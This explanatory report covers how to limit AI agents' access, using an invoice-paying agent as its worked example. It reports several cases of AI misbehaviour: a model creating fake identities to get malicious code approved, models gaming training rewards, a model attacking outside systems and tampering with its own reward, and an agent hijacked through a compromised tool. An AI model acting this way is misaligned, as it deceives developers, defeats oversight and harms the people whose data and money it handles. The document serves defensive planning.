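Anthropic wants its models to behave well even when other safeguards fail. This matters because permissions can't fully control how an agent uses its access. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the model created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. This deception was not part of the test. Similarly, a company can permit an agent to pay invoices, but the agent must still judge which ones are genuine.

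Anthropic traces much of this misbehaviour to faulty training tasks that models could pass only, or more easily, by cheating. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training for one model after finding signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as problematic, including some that were broken or rewarded cheating. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 such tasks attacked outside systems in simulations and tampered with its own reward.

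Better training can plausibly make broad access less dangerous, but Anthropic writes that its models "are not perfectly aligned". OpenAI has made similar efforts, such as rewarding models that report a broken task. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored slightly worse than its predecessor at leaving users' data alone, so customers can't assume that each new model will be safer than the last.

Other companies would not rely on the model alone. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what organisations told NIST about securing agents. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, all called for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Another filing cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Success rates were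 far lower in the public hijacking competition, which counted every failed attempt.

Anthropic has been similarly cautious with its own systems. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It would have had less reason to do this if it trusted its models to behave well under any conditions.

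### One request, several answers

Suppose a company receives 300 invoices a month and wants an agent to read its mail, match each invoice to an order, pay it and answer suppliers' questions. Under Meta's Rule of Two, such an agent would need supervision. None of the parties has addressed this exact case, so the table applies their general positions to it.

| Position | Grants | Withholds | Checks and ways to undo | Cost in usefulness |
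|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fixed tools for mail, accounts and payments | Freedom to write and run its own code | A person can refuse or override an action | Small, except for invoices the tools can't handle |
| Six agencies, read strictly | Nothing, since company mail and invoices are sensitive | The whole job | None needed | Staff do all the work |
| The agencies' detailed advice and NIST | Its own account, an invoice mailbox, draft payments and replies | The owner's logins, other mail, control of the logs | A person approves payments | Staff time for approvals |
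| Users who favour broad access | The owner's mail and bank logins | Nothing | Whatever the bank and mail service can reverse | None until something goes wrong |
| Anthropic | Wide access, with an automated reviewer | Actions that the reviewer blocks | A person reviews high-stakes steps | Some harmless actions blocked |

The ban on full autonomy would not cover an agent with a fixed payment tool, which falls below the level that Mitchell and colleagues reject. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but their autonomy levels provide no way to limit its payments.

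In a similar scenario from the agencies, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and inherits the agent's broad access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have acted.

If a person spends two minutes approving each of the 300 payments, approvals take ten hours a month. The company could reduce this by having the bank enforce limits on the agent's account. For example, the agent might be allowed to make payments of up to $500 without approval, to a total of $2,000 a day, if the company has paid the supplier before and the bank details haven't changed. If 30 invoices a month fall outside these limits, approvals take one hour. A fake invoice with a new account number would go to a person. If the agent began making wrong payments on a Friday and nobody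 looked until Monday morning, it could send at most $6,000, and only to known suppliers, who would probably return it.

Mail needs different limits. The company can let the agent archive messages but not delete them, and send only fixed replies, such as a payment date, leaving all others to a person. A separate address for invoices would keep the agent from seeing contracts and staff matters. Employees would then have to forward invoices that arrive elsewhere, and the agent could not check an old conversation about a disputed bill. Giving it the whole mailbox would avoid these problems, but no bank limit or undo period would help if it then sent a confidential contract to the wrong supplier.
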